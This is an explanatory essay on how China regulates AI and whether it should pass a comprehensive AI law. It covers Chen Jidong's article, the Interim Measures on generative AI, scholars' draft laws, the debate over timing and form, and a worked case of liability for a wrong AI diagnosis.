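# Chen Jidong on the structure of a comprehensive Chinese AI law

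## Chen Jidong and the AI rules China already has

China regulates artificial intelligence through many separate rules. Ministries have written rules for particular technologies, including generative AI and recommendation algorithms. Shenzhen and Shanghai have local laws to promote the industry. Older statutes on cybersecurity and data apply to AI systems much as they apply to other software. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law, meaning one national statute that covers AI in general, though the government put such a law on its annual agenda in 2023. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one and, if so, how soon and in what form.

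Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) is one of the scholars who write on that question. His fourteen-page article on AI legislation, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, appeared in the first 2026 issue of the *Journal of Shanghai Institute of Socialism*. The institute is a political academy, and its journal is not a law review. Chen probably teaches at Tongji University's law school in Shanghai, and he probably also wrote a 2023 article in *Oriental Law* (东方法学) on the theory and core issues of AI law, but both points still need confirmation.

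Cui's *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)*, an annual survey that the Shanghai Law Society started in 2019, also lists a Chen Jidong as one of five deputy directors of its editorial department. The Shanghai connection makes it plausible that this is the same man, but he could be a namesake, since the list gives no institution for him and the English edition prints the name without Chinese characters.

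### Statutes, regulations and ministry rules

How much a rule can demand depends, in China, on who made it. Four levels matter for AI.

| Level | Who makes it | An example that touches AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations on Network Data Security Management |
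| Ministry rule (部门规章) | A ministry or other central agency, alone or with others | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
| Local regulation (地方性法规) | A provincial or city people's congress, or its standing committee | Shanghai's regulation on the AI industry |

A statute overrides everything below it. A ministry rule is supposed to carry out an existing provision of a statute or a State Council regulation. Without that basis it may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties, and the State Council caps the fines it can set. Documents titled "measures" or "provisions" are usually ministry rules, but the title alone does not determine a document's legal level.

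Ministries issued most of China's AI-specific rules. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law supply the general legal framework for AI. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law add more specific rules on data and security. Ministry rules then cover particular applications: recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for synthetic media such as deepfakes.

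Zhi thinks the legislature should in due course move the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and key technologies, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi calls it a solid legal basis for AI that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable. That seems generous, because the article puts no specific duty on companies that develop or sell AI systems. Its practical use is more likely to be in supporting later rules.

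### What the Interim Measures cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) are the best known of the ministry rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies in July 2023, and they have been in force since 15 August 2023. *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes them as China's first dedicated legislation on generative AI. "Interim" signals that the regulators expect to revise them, not that they lapse on a set date.

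Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that use generative AI to supply text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The main duties fall on providers, meaning the organisations and individuals that offer such a service, including through a programming interface that other companies can build on. The Measures also place much lighter obligations on users, meaning those who generate content with the service.

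The same article excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore do not apply to a laboratory that only trains a model. Nor do they apply to a bank that builds a chatbot for its own staff, unless it opens the chatbot to its customers. News publishing, film production and literary creation follow their own rules where the state has made them. The Measures cover only generated content, so they do not apply to a system that scores loan applicants or steers a car.

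Other ministry rules cover part of that space. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deep synthesis in January 2023. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in Liaowang, a news magazine of the state agency Xinhua, mentions two more sets, one on ethics review of AI and one on AI services that imitate human interaction. Each set starts from a technology or a kind of service. A new kind of AI system may fall under several of them or under none.

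The legal scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation"), criticise the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI for not applying outside China, which they attribute partly to the rules' low legal rank. They worry that foreign companies could escape Chinese law by storing Chinese citizens' data abroad or running their algorithms on foreign servers.

The criticism is fair when applied to the ministry rules, but it overstates the gap. The Interim Measures let the Cyberspace Administration arrange technical measures, in practice blocking, against services offered from abroad that break Chinese rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, being a statute, already covers some handling of data outside China, including handling done to offer products or services to people in China. Existing law is harder to apply to a foreign AI system that affects Chinese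 interests without serving the Chinese public or using personal data.

The Interim Measures rely largely on higher-ranking laws for penalties. When a provider violates the Measures, the authorities punish it under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another applicable statute or State Council regulation. If none of these provides a penalty, the authorities issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem under the Measures themselves. They suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

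Several agencies enforce China's AI rules. Xu and Zhang name five central bodies with a role in AI regulation: the market regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and the ministries responsible for industry, science and public security. They warn that agencies may write overlapping rules to enlarge their own powers, and may pass a problem back and forth when it crosses several fields. Both are familiar complaints about Chinese administration, though Xu and Zhang do not cite a specific AI example of either.

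Local legislatures have gone further than the national one, at least in form. Shenzhen's adopted its *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) on 30 August 2022, and Shanghai's adopted its *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) on 22 September. Both regulations promote the AI industry and were written before chatbots reached the general public. A larger group of drafts followed in 2026. Liaowang reported in October that drafts from Jiangsu province and from Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first review, and that Guangzhou was preparing for a third. The officials and experts it interviewed thought these laws were useful as trials, but left it to national legislation to settle the large questions, such as who is responsible for what an AI system does and what rights citizens have.

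### The official timetable, 2023 to 2026

A national statute usually has to pass through two institutions. The State Council prepares many of the bills, which the Ministry of Justice checks, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then debates them, normally in three readings. Each institution publishes its own legislative plans, and their plans for AI have not always matched.

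In June 2023 the State Council published its plan for that year, which included preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. Three months later the Standing Committee published the legislative plan for its five-year term, which, as Xu and Zhang point out, did not include an AI law. The State Council still listed the draft again in its 2024 plan, in the same preparatory category. Xu and Zhang interpret this back-and-forth as a sign of how complicated the government found the choice between one general law and several specific ones, though the plans contain no explanation.

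By 2026 the wording had changed. At the legislature's annual session that spring, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up the study of legislation on AI and other fields. Both institutions published their plans for the year on 11 May, and Legal Daily reproduced the relevant passages. The State Council planned to "improve AI governance, and accelerate comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI" (完善人工智能治理，加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). According to Zhi, its plan also called for faster legislation on important areas of use and on what AI systems have in common, such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security.

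The Standing Committee's plan was more cautious. It included legislative projects on "the healthy development of AI" and other matters (人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目). The bodies concerned were to "press ahead with research and drafting" (抓紧开展调研和起草工作), and the committee would schedule debate "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). Zhi describes these projects as items held in preparation for review.

The 2026 commitment is looser in one respect, because the State Council named only a subject, whereas in 2023 it had named a document, the draft AI law. The Standing Committee's wording suggests that much of the drafting was still to come, and neither passage sets a date. But AI now appeared in the plans of both institutions, and the word "comprehensive" (综合性) still points towards a law on AI in general.

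The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since spoken about the law at least once, and possibly a second time at a press conference on 31 July 2026. The technology site IThome reported in its headline that the commission would speed up the AI Law, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). But the remarks it attributed to the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, were about monitoring risks, early warning and emergency response, and dealing with the effects of AI on jobs and incomes. The headline may reflect something else he told the journalists, though it is weak evidence of a new commitment.

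The statement of 3 November is much clearer. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that, at another of the commission's press conferences, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). This legislation would be the main support for a whole system of AI laws and regulations. The government would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important areas of use, and would set safety standards and ethical norms for the full life cycle of AI systems.

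Under the plan Wang described, a general law and narrower rules would develop together. The plan closely follows the one the State Council issued in May, and the main new element is the word "foundational". Wang's commission also does not pass statutes. The Beijing News reporter Chen Lu (2026), in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice also called for AI-related legislation that week, in connection with a Beijing conference on international commercial law. Caixin noted that on 4 November China still had no national statute dedicated to AI.

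### Drafts from outside the government

With no official text to discuss, scholars have written their own drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released version 1.0 of its Model Law in August 2023 and version 2.0 in 2024. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the English translation published by a Stanford University project, includes a note that the text is an unofficial scholars' draft. The name "Model Law" could lead foreign readers to think that a government or international body has approved it as a template.

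The Scholars' Draft followed in March 2024. Its full title is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)*. Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote it with colleagues including Cheng Ying. Zhang teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, and Yang at Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Cheng is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

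Neither text has any official force. They matter because they turn a general wish for an AI law into specific articles that people can object to. Zhang and Yang also took part in a journal forum in *人工智能法* with Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and five others (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors observed in their introduction that most academics now wanted faster AI legislation, but that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute. More drafts have appeared since, including one from Zhejiang University that Caixin covered in October 2026.

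## Whether to pass one general AI law, and when

Chen's *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* came out in the *Journal of Shanghai Institute of Socialism* on 16 January 2026, four months before the government again included AI legislation in its plans for the year. The article's public record includes its title, its pages and the column it appeared in, "The Intelligent Revolution and Global Governance" (智能革命与全球治理), but not an abstract or the text. His authorship of the 2023 article in *Oriental Law* also remains unconfirmed. There is therefore too little evidence to say what Chen thinks AI law should regulate, which issues he treats as core, or whether he prefers general provisions to sector-specific rules.

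The title at least raises the problem that a law on a fast-changing technology may be out of date almost as soon as it passes. The Chinese is blunter than the English, since 消亡 means to die out. "Thrilling leap" (惊险的跳跃) is the phrase Chinese translations of Marx's *Capital* use for the leap a commodity makes when someone buys it. Marx wrote that if the leap fails, the owner is the one who gets hurt. The image could suit a statute that has passed and now has to work in practice, but that is a guess about Chen's meaning. The title ends in a question mark, so it doesn't give his answer.

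Other scholars have published answers to the same problem. They disagree about the form of the law as much as about its date.

### The case for a general law

One argument for a general law is that the AI rules in China's various laws share no common purpose, so regulators miss some activities and cover others twice. Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes this argument in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* and proposes a dedicated AI law with trust as its central aim. A shared aim would help courts and ministries interpret unclear rules. But it would not settle which ministry has to handle a given complaint, so the law would also need articles on which ministry is in charge of what.

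Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, has a more recent reason for wanting a general law. According to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), he told a meeting in September 2026 that AI is no longer only a tool for processing information and increasingly consists of systems that act in the world. He was concerned about the difficulties that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, create for property, trade, platform liability and fact-finding in court. He wants rules on agents' identity, authorisation, records and control, and he called for faster work on a basic AI law (人工智能基本法). His argument has some force against purely sector-specific rules, because an agent that books and pays for a clinic appointment is active in both healthcare and payments.

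Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters of the Scholars' Draft, argues in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?") for a law in the style of general provisions (总则). These are the part of a Chinese statute that sets the aims, principles, definitions and scope for everything after it. The law would aim to promote development, put people first in its design, and draw on what China has learned from regulating the internet. The legislature would then complete the system step by step. Zhang wants the law to cope with uncertainty about how AI will develop, and general provisions suit that purpose because they contain little that a new kind of model could make obsolete.

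China built its Civil Code, a larger body of law, this way. The National People's Congress passed the General Provisions of the Civil Law in March 2017 and the full code, which opens with a revised version of them, in May 2020. The precedent is encouraging but not exact, because China already had mature statutes on contracts, property and torts in 2017. The ministry rules on AI are newer, lower in rank and much narrower.

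Hu Ming and Hong Tao of Zhejiang University would pass more than one statute. In *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024), they argue that researchers should now ask how China should legislate, not whether it should. They find that other countries have used either a unified, top-down model or a dispersed one. For China, they propose "domain-integrated legislation" (领域融贯型立法), which consists of a basic law with an industry promotion law and a technical standards law as its branches. They draw on "Law 3.0", the legal theorist Roger Brownsword's name for an approach in which lawmakers consider technical solutions alongside rules. This may be why they propose a separate statute for standards.

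This design is attractive because the legislature could revise each statute separately. It could change the standards law, for example, without reopening the debate about risk. But passing several statutes would take longer than passing one. China also already has a Standardization Law, so Hu and Hong would need to show what a second one, for AI alone, would add.

### The case for sectors first, or for waiting

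Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, the deputy dean of Peking University's law school, argued in a joint interview in 2026 that China should instead write targeted rules for concrete problems first and move to a comprehensive law once the necessary conditions are in place. The excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) do not separate the two men's answers, so the argument may come from either of them.

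Their best point is that a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit model can do very different kinds of harm, so a law that covers both may be too general to help with either. The national legislature can also learn from court cases, local laws and pilot projects. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, found this pattern in autonomous driving and financial AI, where local experiments led to national standards. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues recommend that China legislate in phases.

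Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on smart vehicles shows how specific a sector rule can be. If a fully self-driving car with nobody at the wheel is at fault in an accident, its owner or manager pays first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused it. The drafters of a general AI law would have had trouble writing a rule this usable for every kind of AI at once.

The argument for regulating sector by sector first is weaker for the gaps that the interview lists. Zhi and Dai's current priorities include data circulation, intellectual property and liability. But liability for harm caused by AI arises in every sector, and under China's Legislation Law only a statute can set the basic rules of civil law. The legislature could amend the Civil Code and the Copyright Law instead of passing an AI law, which would fit the interview's position quite well but would still require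 national legislation rather than ministry rules. The excerpts also give no test for when conditions are ready for a general law, so it is hard to hold anyone to passing one later.

Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics comes closer to giving a test. In *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025), he argues that a unified law in a new technical field has to be both novel and systematic. He thinks conditions are not yet fully ready for one, because legislative thinking has not finished shifting and law can respond to technology only late and in part. He would base the eventual law on two ideas, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, which he sees as evolving together. Without such a basis, an AI Law might only repeat the existing rules on data, content and products.

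That risk is real, but Mei sets a high standard. China's 2018 E-Commerce Law contains much familiar contract, consumer and platform law, and courts apply it without a theory of what makes e-commerce distinct.

Some of the bluntest warnings came at a symposium on AI agents and legislation at Tongji University on 6 June 2026. Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) summarizes the event and does not list Chen among the speakers. Zhou Hanhua, a professor at Tongji and an officer of the China Law Society's section on internet law, called his talk "Painting Ghosts Is Easiest". The title comes from a story in the ancient book *Han Feizi*, in which a painter finds dogs and horses hard to paint because everyone knows what they look like, and ghosts easy because nobody does.

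Zhou warned against copying foreign laws and against the illusion that legislation can guard against extreme risks. He also questioned the habitual assumption that strong government regulation in advance will prevent harm. At the same event, Wang Linghao of Zhejiang University urged restraining the impulse to legislate.

Zhou has a point that lawmakers have little evidence to check their rules against when nobody has yet observed the danger. But a statute can still require developers to test their systems and report accidents, and it can give an agency the power to halt a system, though none of this guarantees safety. Zhou also does not seem to oppose every AI law, since he wanted legislation to advance "in a rational spirit".

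*中國人工智能立法* (2026), published the same month in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes a related complaint. It argues that people who want early, strict and all-round regulation overlook how much AI systems differ in maturity, ability and setting. This is a stronger objection to uniform duties than to a general law, which could let the duties vary.

Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, also supported waiting. He told a forum in spring 2025 that there was no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). By December the government adviser Shi Jianzhong was calling for progress on AI legislation in Legal Daily, MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported. The official plans of May 2026 moved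 closer to Shi's position.

### Whether general provisions can work without detailed rules

How much guidance general provisions can give depends on who has to apply them, and engineers need numbers and procedures. The Interim Measures oblige providers to use training data from lawful sources and to improve its quality. Providers got a more usable test only in early 2024, more than six months after the Measures took effect, when the national standards committee for cybersecurity published a technical document on generative AI. Under that document, providers were not to collect data from any source in which more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or harmful. General provisions would be even further from an engineer's daily work than the Measures are.

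Judges can do more with broad wording, because they interpret it all the time. The Scholars' Draft by Zhang and colleagues would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and it would protect content that people create with AI's help. It also sets out situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. A court could apply such articles as soon as they took effect, without waiting for sector-specific rules. But articles this definite go beyond general provisions in the strict sense. A law made up only of aims and principles would give judges much less to apply and very little help to someone suing over a faulty AI system.

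General provisions could matter most to ministries, whose rules need a basis in higher law. An article authorising rules on AI agents would immediately widen what ministries may do. When a statute expressly requires a state body to write supporting rules, the Legislation Law normally gives that body one year from the day the statute takes effect and requires it to explain any delay to the Standing Committee. General provisions can therefore get ministries to issue the missing rules, provided they say that a ministry shall issue them and not merely that the state encourages good practice.

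Even so, detailed rules can come years after the law they supplement. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both took effect in the autumn of 2021, but the State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management, which fill in parts of both, followed only in January 2025. In the meantime, companies had the statutes and a patchwork of narrower rules. A general AI law would probably start in much the same position, with the existing ministry rules still in force beneath it.

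### Fast change and the EU's postponement

The main argument for waiting is that it gives lawmakers time to learn. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, tell American lawmakers that the best policy comes from experience and that rushing to regulate cuts the learning short. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, warns that a law passed too early may discourage discovery, but that by the time a late one passes, the harm may be well under way and the technology may have produced billionaires ready to capture the regulators.

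These are American arguments, and waiting would have a different effect in China. Chinese ministries would keep issuing rules while the legislature waited, so delay would leave them in charge of AI regulation for longer, without a statute written to direct them.

Yao Xu of Fudan University suggests that the wider effects of a new thing may take about ten years to become visible, but still wants lawmakers to act, in small, fast, repeated steps (*Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, Fudan University, 2026). At the Tongji symposium a month later, Yao added that the steps should be reversible. *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026) similarly describes China's existing AI legislation as "small, quick and flexible" (小快灵). Its writer is an unnamed associate professor at Tongji's law school, and nothing identifies the writer as Chen.

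A short statute that delegates the detail suits that method better than a detailed one, which is slow to pass and change. Lin Huanmin, now at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposed a law of this kind in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024). It would set broad rights and duties, including some new rights. Regulators would adjust the rest through delegated legislation and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a product under supervision before the ordinary rules apply in full.

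China's rules on sending personal data abroad show both the benefit and the danger of leaving details to an agency. The Personal Information Protection Law let the Cyberspace Administration decide how much data a company could handle before it needed a security assessment to send any abroad. The agency set strict limits in 2022. In March 2024 it loosened them and exempted most companies that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year, and the legislature did not have to amend the law. But the agency could tighten the limits just as quickly, and Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry rule. So how a short AI law restricts delegation would matter more than its length.

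The European Union wrote detailed duties into the statute itself. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

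Opponents of a detailed Chinese law can fairly cite the EU's experience. The EU set deadlines before the technical standards that would help companies comply were ready, and the standards were then delayed. Changing the deadlines took a formal proposal in November 2025 and months of negotiation, while companies prepared for a date that was later moved.

The postponement is weaker evidence for regulating sector by sector. *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), a Chinese critique of the Act, traces the Act's difficulties to its attempt to regulate AI risk uniformly, and recommends that China instead regulate according to the setting in which AI is used. That may be right, but late standards would also have delayed a set of sector-specific laws.

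The Act also did not become obsolete as soon as it was enacted. The amendment delayed the high-risk duties without repealing them, and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU therefore used its general law to address a newly prominent harm. Technical change had outpaced the text more clearly before enactment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

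A short law with delegated duties would have had to wait for the same standards, but the government could have changed the start date without going back to the legislature. Drafters of a longer law could get much of that benefit by tying the start of each duty to the publication of the standard it depends on. The Commission proposed something close to this in November 2025, with final deadlines as a backstop, but the EU's legislators chose fixed dates.

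## How the law would sort risks and divide duties

A general AI law has to settle which systems need stricter rules and who must follow them. Chen's views on both questions are unknown, but the scholars' drafts show what the choices are.

Both drafts use risk-based classification, sorting AI systems by the harm they could do and giving each class its own duties. They also divide duties along the AI value chain, from the developers who build a model through its providers to the users.

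### Which systems get stricter rules

Article 3 of the Interim Measures calls for "classified and graded" supervision of generative AI, and Article 16 leaves the regulators to write the rules for it. The Measures themselves contain no classes of risk, but they single out services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 requires providers of such services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. By August 2024 the regulators had 2,579 algorithms on file, according to a count that Wang and colleagues cite, but only 188 were in the category for generative AI.

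This test makes sense for an agency whose main job is policing online content. It is a poor guide to physical danger, because a chatbot that comments on the news meets the test more easily than software that reads scans for doctors.

The Scholars' Draft has a special class called critical AI. Article 50 of the text by Zhang and colleagues puts three kinds of system in it, and other laws can add more:

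- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models, meaning general models that others build on, above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use

The draft does not set that level. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

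Under Article 62, the authorities identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider then has seven working days from receiving notice to register (Article 53). It does not need a permit just because its system is critical, but it still needs any licence that other laws require (Article 49). A separate chapter, Articles 69 to 77, adds rules for particular settings and technologies, including courts, news, medicine, self-driving cars and credit scoring. A critical AI system may also have to follow these rules.

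Article 42 requires all developers and providers to assess security risks before launch and again after any significant change. Wang and colleagues describe this design as free of entry barriers, with duties that start only once the authorities have designated a system as critical, but that is true only of the extra duties.

Article 95 excludes scientific research, personal use, and free and open-source AI. The open-source exclusion could be very large, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download major models for free. The draft does not define "open-source", so it is unclear whether a company qualifies if it releases a model's weights but keeps its training data secret.

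The Model Law is stricter about what happens before launch. It centers on a negative list of AI activities that need a permit before they begin. The regulator draws up the list by weighing a system's economic and social importance against the harm that could follow if someone attacked or misused it (Article 23; article numbers are from DigiChina's translation of version 1.0). Both developers and providers need the permit, so a company could break the law by starting work on a listed product without one, even if it never sells the product (Article 24).

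An applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge (Article 25). The regulator has 45 days to decide on a complete application and can extend this by ten days (Article 27). The permit holder must reapply if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk (Article 29). This could be the most burdensome rule in the draft for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

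For anything not on the list, the provider only has to make a filing within ten working days of launch (Article 44). Version 2.0 kept permits and filings clearly separate to avoid overburdening the industry, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). Wang and colleagues report that it also added an ethics committee, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in safety. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) kept the negative list and added protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI.

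Version 1.0 does not include the list. The regulator would publish it at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73), so legislators might vote on the permit system without knowing what would need a permit.

The two drafts also differ on who sorts the risks. The Model Law creates a National AI Office to lead the work (Article 12). The Scholars' Draft leaves each ministry in charge of its own field and adds a national body to coordinate them (Articles 58 to 60). A single office would reduce the buck-passing that Xu Wei and Zhang Limei worry about, but it would have to judge medical software, cars and bank models, which existing agencies know better. For a tool like the diagnostic assistant discussed below, the ministries look like the safer choice, provided one of them makes the final decision.

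### What developers, providers and users must do

Besides using lawful training data, a provider under the Interim Measures must obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it (Article 7) and train the people who label the data (Article 8). It is responsible for the content its service produces (Article 9). It must tell people what the service is for and keep minors from becoming over-reliant on it (Article 10), protect what users type in (Article 11), and label generated images and video (Article 12). When it finds illegal content, it must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter (Article 14). Article 4 bans several kinds of content and requires respect for other people's rights, and it applies to users too.

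The April 2023 consultation draft was harsher. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin of the law firm Han Kun write in *平衡与发展* (2023) that public comments led regulators to exempt development and internal use. They expect the exemption to ease the burden on companies still building a model. The regulators also removed the draft's own fines, as PwC noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023).

The exemption leaves a gap when one company builds a model and another offers it to the public, because the Measures do not specify how the second company should answer for training data it never saw. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document with the 5 percent limit on harmful data, partly closed this gap by requiring providers to build only on foundation models already on file with the regulator.

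The Scholars' Draft binds developers directly. They must improve the quality of their training data (Article 45), and both developers and providers must prevent security incidents and report serious ones (Articles 41 and 43). For critical AI, both must set up a security management unit and name a responsible person (Article 52), and prepare an emergency plan (Article 56). They must also assess its risks at least once a year (Article 54), disclose the risks they find, and let users supervise the system effectively (Article 55). Serious violations could cost a company 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover (Article 82).

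This list's weakness is that it gives developers and providers almost the same duties. If both must assess the same product every year, each may leave the difficult part to the other. Article 90 requires the developer of a foundation model to sign a contract with those who build on it, covering permitted uses, how risks are handled and legal liability. But a small company would have little power to negotiate such a contract with a large developer.

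The Model Law divides duties more clearly. Article 43 requires developers of foundation models to manage the model's risks and data, write fair rules for its use, help companies that build on it comply, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They must also set up a supervisory body consisting mainly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year. Providers must audit their products at least every two years (Article 46), and those with products on the negative list must also ensure that a person can take over at any time (Article 50).

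Its most useful rule for the value chain, Article 34, requires a provider that finds a security defect or suffers an incident to tell the developer, who must investigate at once. If the fault arose during development, the developer must warn every other provider and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is fixed. The Scholars' Draft has no equivalent, though the contract under Article 90 could include one.

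Both drafts require little of professional users. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong propose that professionals whose use of generative AI is high-risk should manage that risk, check the quality of the data they enter, and keep the system up to date. This seems right for hospitals, which control what goes into a diagnostic tool and may run it for years after buying it.

### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis

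Suppose Company A trains a general model and sells access to it. Company B builds a diagnostic assistant on the model and sells it to a hospital. A doctor follows the assistant's mistaken advice and sends home a patient, who then suffers serious harm.

The permits and filings would be as follows.

| | Interim Measures | Scholars' Draft | Model Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (model) | Probably none for the sale to B | Registration if the authorities designate the model as critical AI | Permit before development if the model is on the negative list; otherwise a filing after launch |
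| Company B (assistant) | None if only hospital staff use it | Registration if the authorities designate the assistant as critical AI | Permit before development if the assistant is on the negative list; otherwise a filing after launch |
| Hospital | None for internal use | No AI registration, but the usual medical licences (Article 72) | None as a user |

That conclusion is only probable because Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts a company that supplies generative AI through a programming interface as a provider, while Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public. Selling to one business customer is hard to call a public service. If A also runs a popular chatbot, it must file for the chatbot.

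Company B may need another permit under China's medical device rules, which are separate from AI law. China sorts medical devices into three classes, and makers must register products in the two higher ones before selling them. Under the device regulator's 2021 guidance, AI software is normally a medical device if it analyses data from other devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. An assistant that works only from typed symptoms may not need registration, even though its mistakes could be just as dangerous.

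The Interim Measures contain no rule on compensation, so today the patient would rely on the Civil Code. A hospital is liable if it or its staff were at fault (Article 1218), which the patient normally has to prove. If the assistant is a defective medical device, the patient can claim from its producer or the hospital without proving fault (Article 1223).

The Scholars' Draft would help the patient most against Company B. Once the assistant counts as critical AI, which seems likely for a tool that affects people's lives, B must pay unless it proves it was not at fault (Article 85). Otherwise the patient must show that B breached one of its duties. The draft does not settle which rule applies if the harm occurs before the authorities have designated the assistant, which could matter a great deal for a new product.

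The hospital is liable if it was at fault (Article 86). Under Article 72, medical staff may treat an AI system's decision only as a reference, so a doctor who followed it without thinking would have a weak defence. But the rule could also shift blame to a doctor who checked the advice carefully and could not have spotted the error.

Company A is harder to hold liable. Wang and colleagues describe the reversed burden of proof as falling on developers, but Article 85 mentions only providers. A does provide the model, so the article could apply if the model is itself critical AI and a court finds that it caused the harm. Article 90 makes A liable alongside B if A knew, or should have known, that B was using the model illegally and did nothing, but a wrong diagnosis is not usually illegal in that sense. The patient's best claim against A is therefore that it failed in one of its own duties, such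 as improving its training data. If A had released the model as free, open-source software, Article 95 would exempt it from the entire law.

Under the Model Law, the patient could sue A and B on the same basis. Article 66 makes developers and providers liable when their AI harms someone and they have not met their obligations, unless they prove they were not at fault. This applies whether or not the product is on the negative list. The article does not make clear whether the patient must first prove that A or B did not meet its obligations. It does not cover users such as the hospital, so the Civil Code would still govern the hospital's liability. Version 3.0's safe harbour might also protect A or B.

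Neither draft has a formula for dividing compensation between A, B and the hospital. The harder problem for the patient is likely to be proving the cause, because the error could come from the model, B's changes to it, or what the doctor typed in. Both drafts require records that could help prove the cause, but neither expressly lets an injured patient see the system's logs. The Scholars' Draft comes closer, since Article 35 lets people demand an explanation from the provider if an AI product may significantly affect their interests. The Model Law gives that right only to users (Article 36), and here the user is the hospital.

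### Objections to sorting by risk

Lin Huanmin objects that risks are hard to assess and sort, and that a law built on managing risk lets harm happen. He would treat AI law as both a law on technology and a law on applications. The first would leave researchers largely free and build ethics into their work, and the second would respond to what AI does in each setting.

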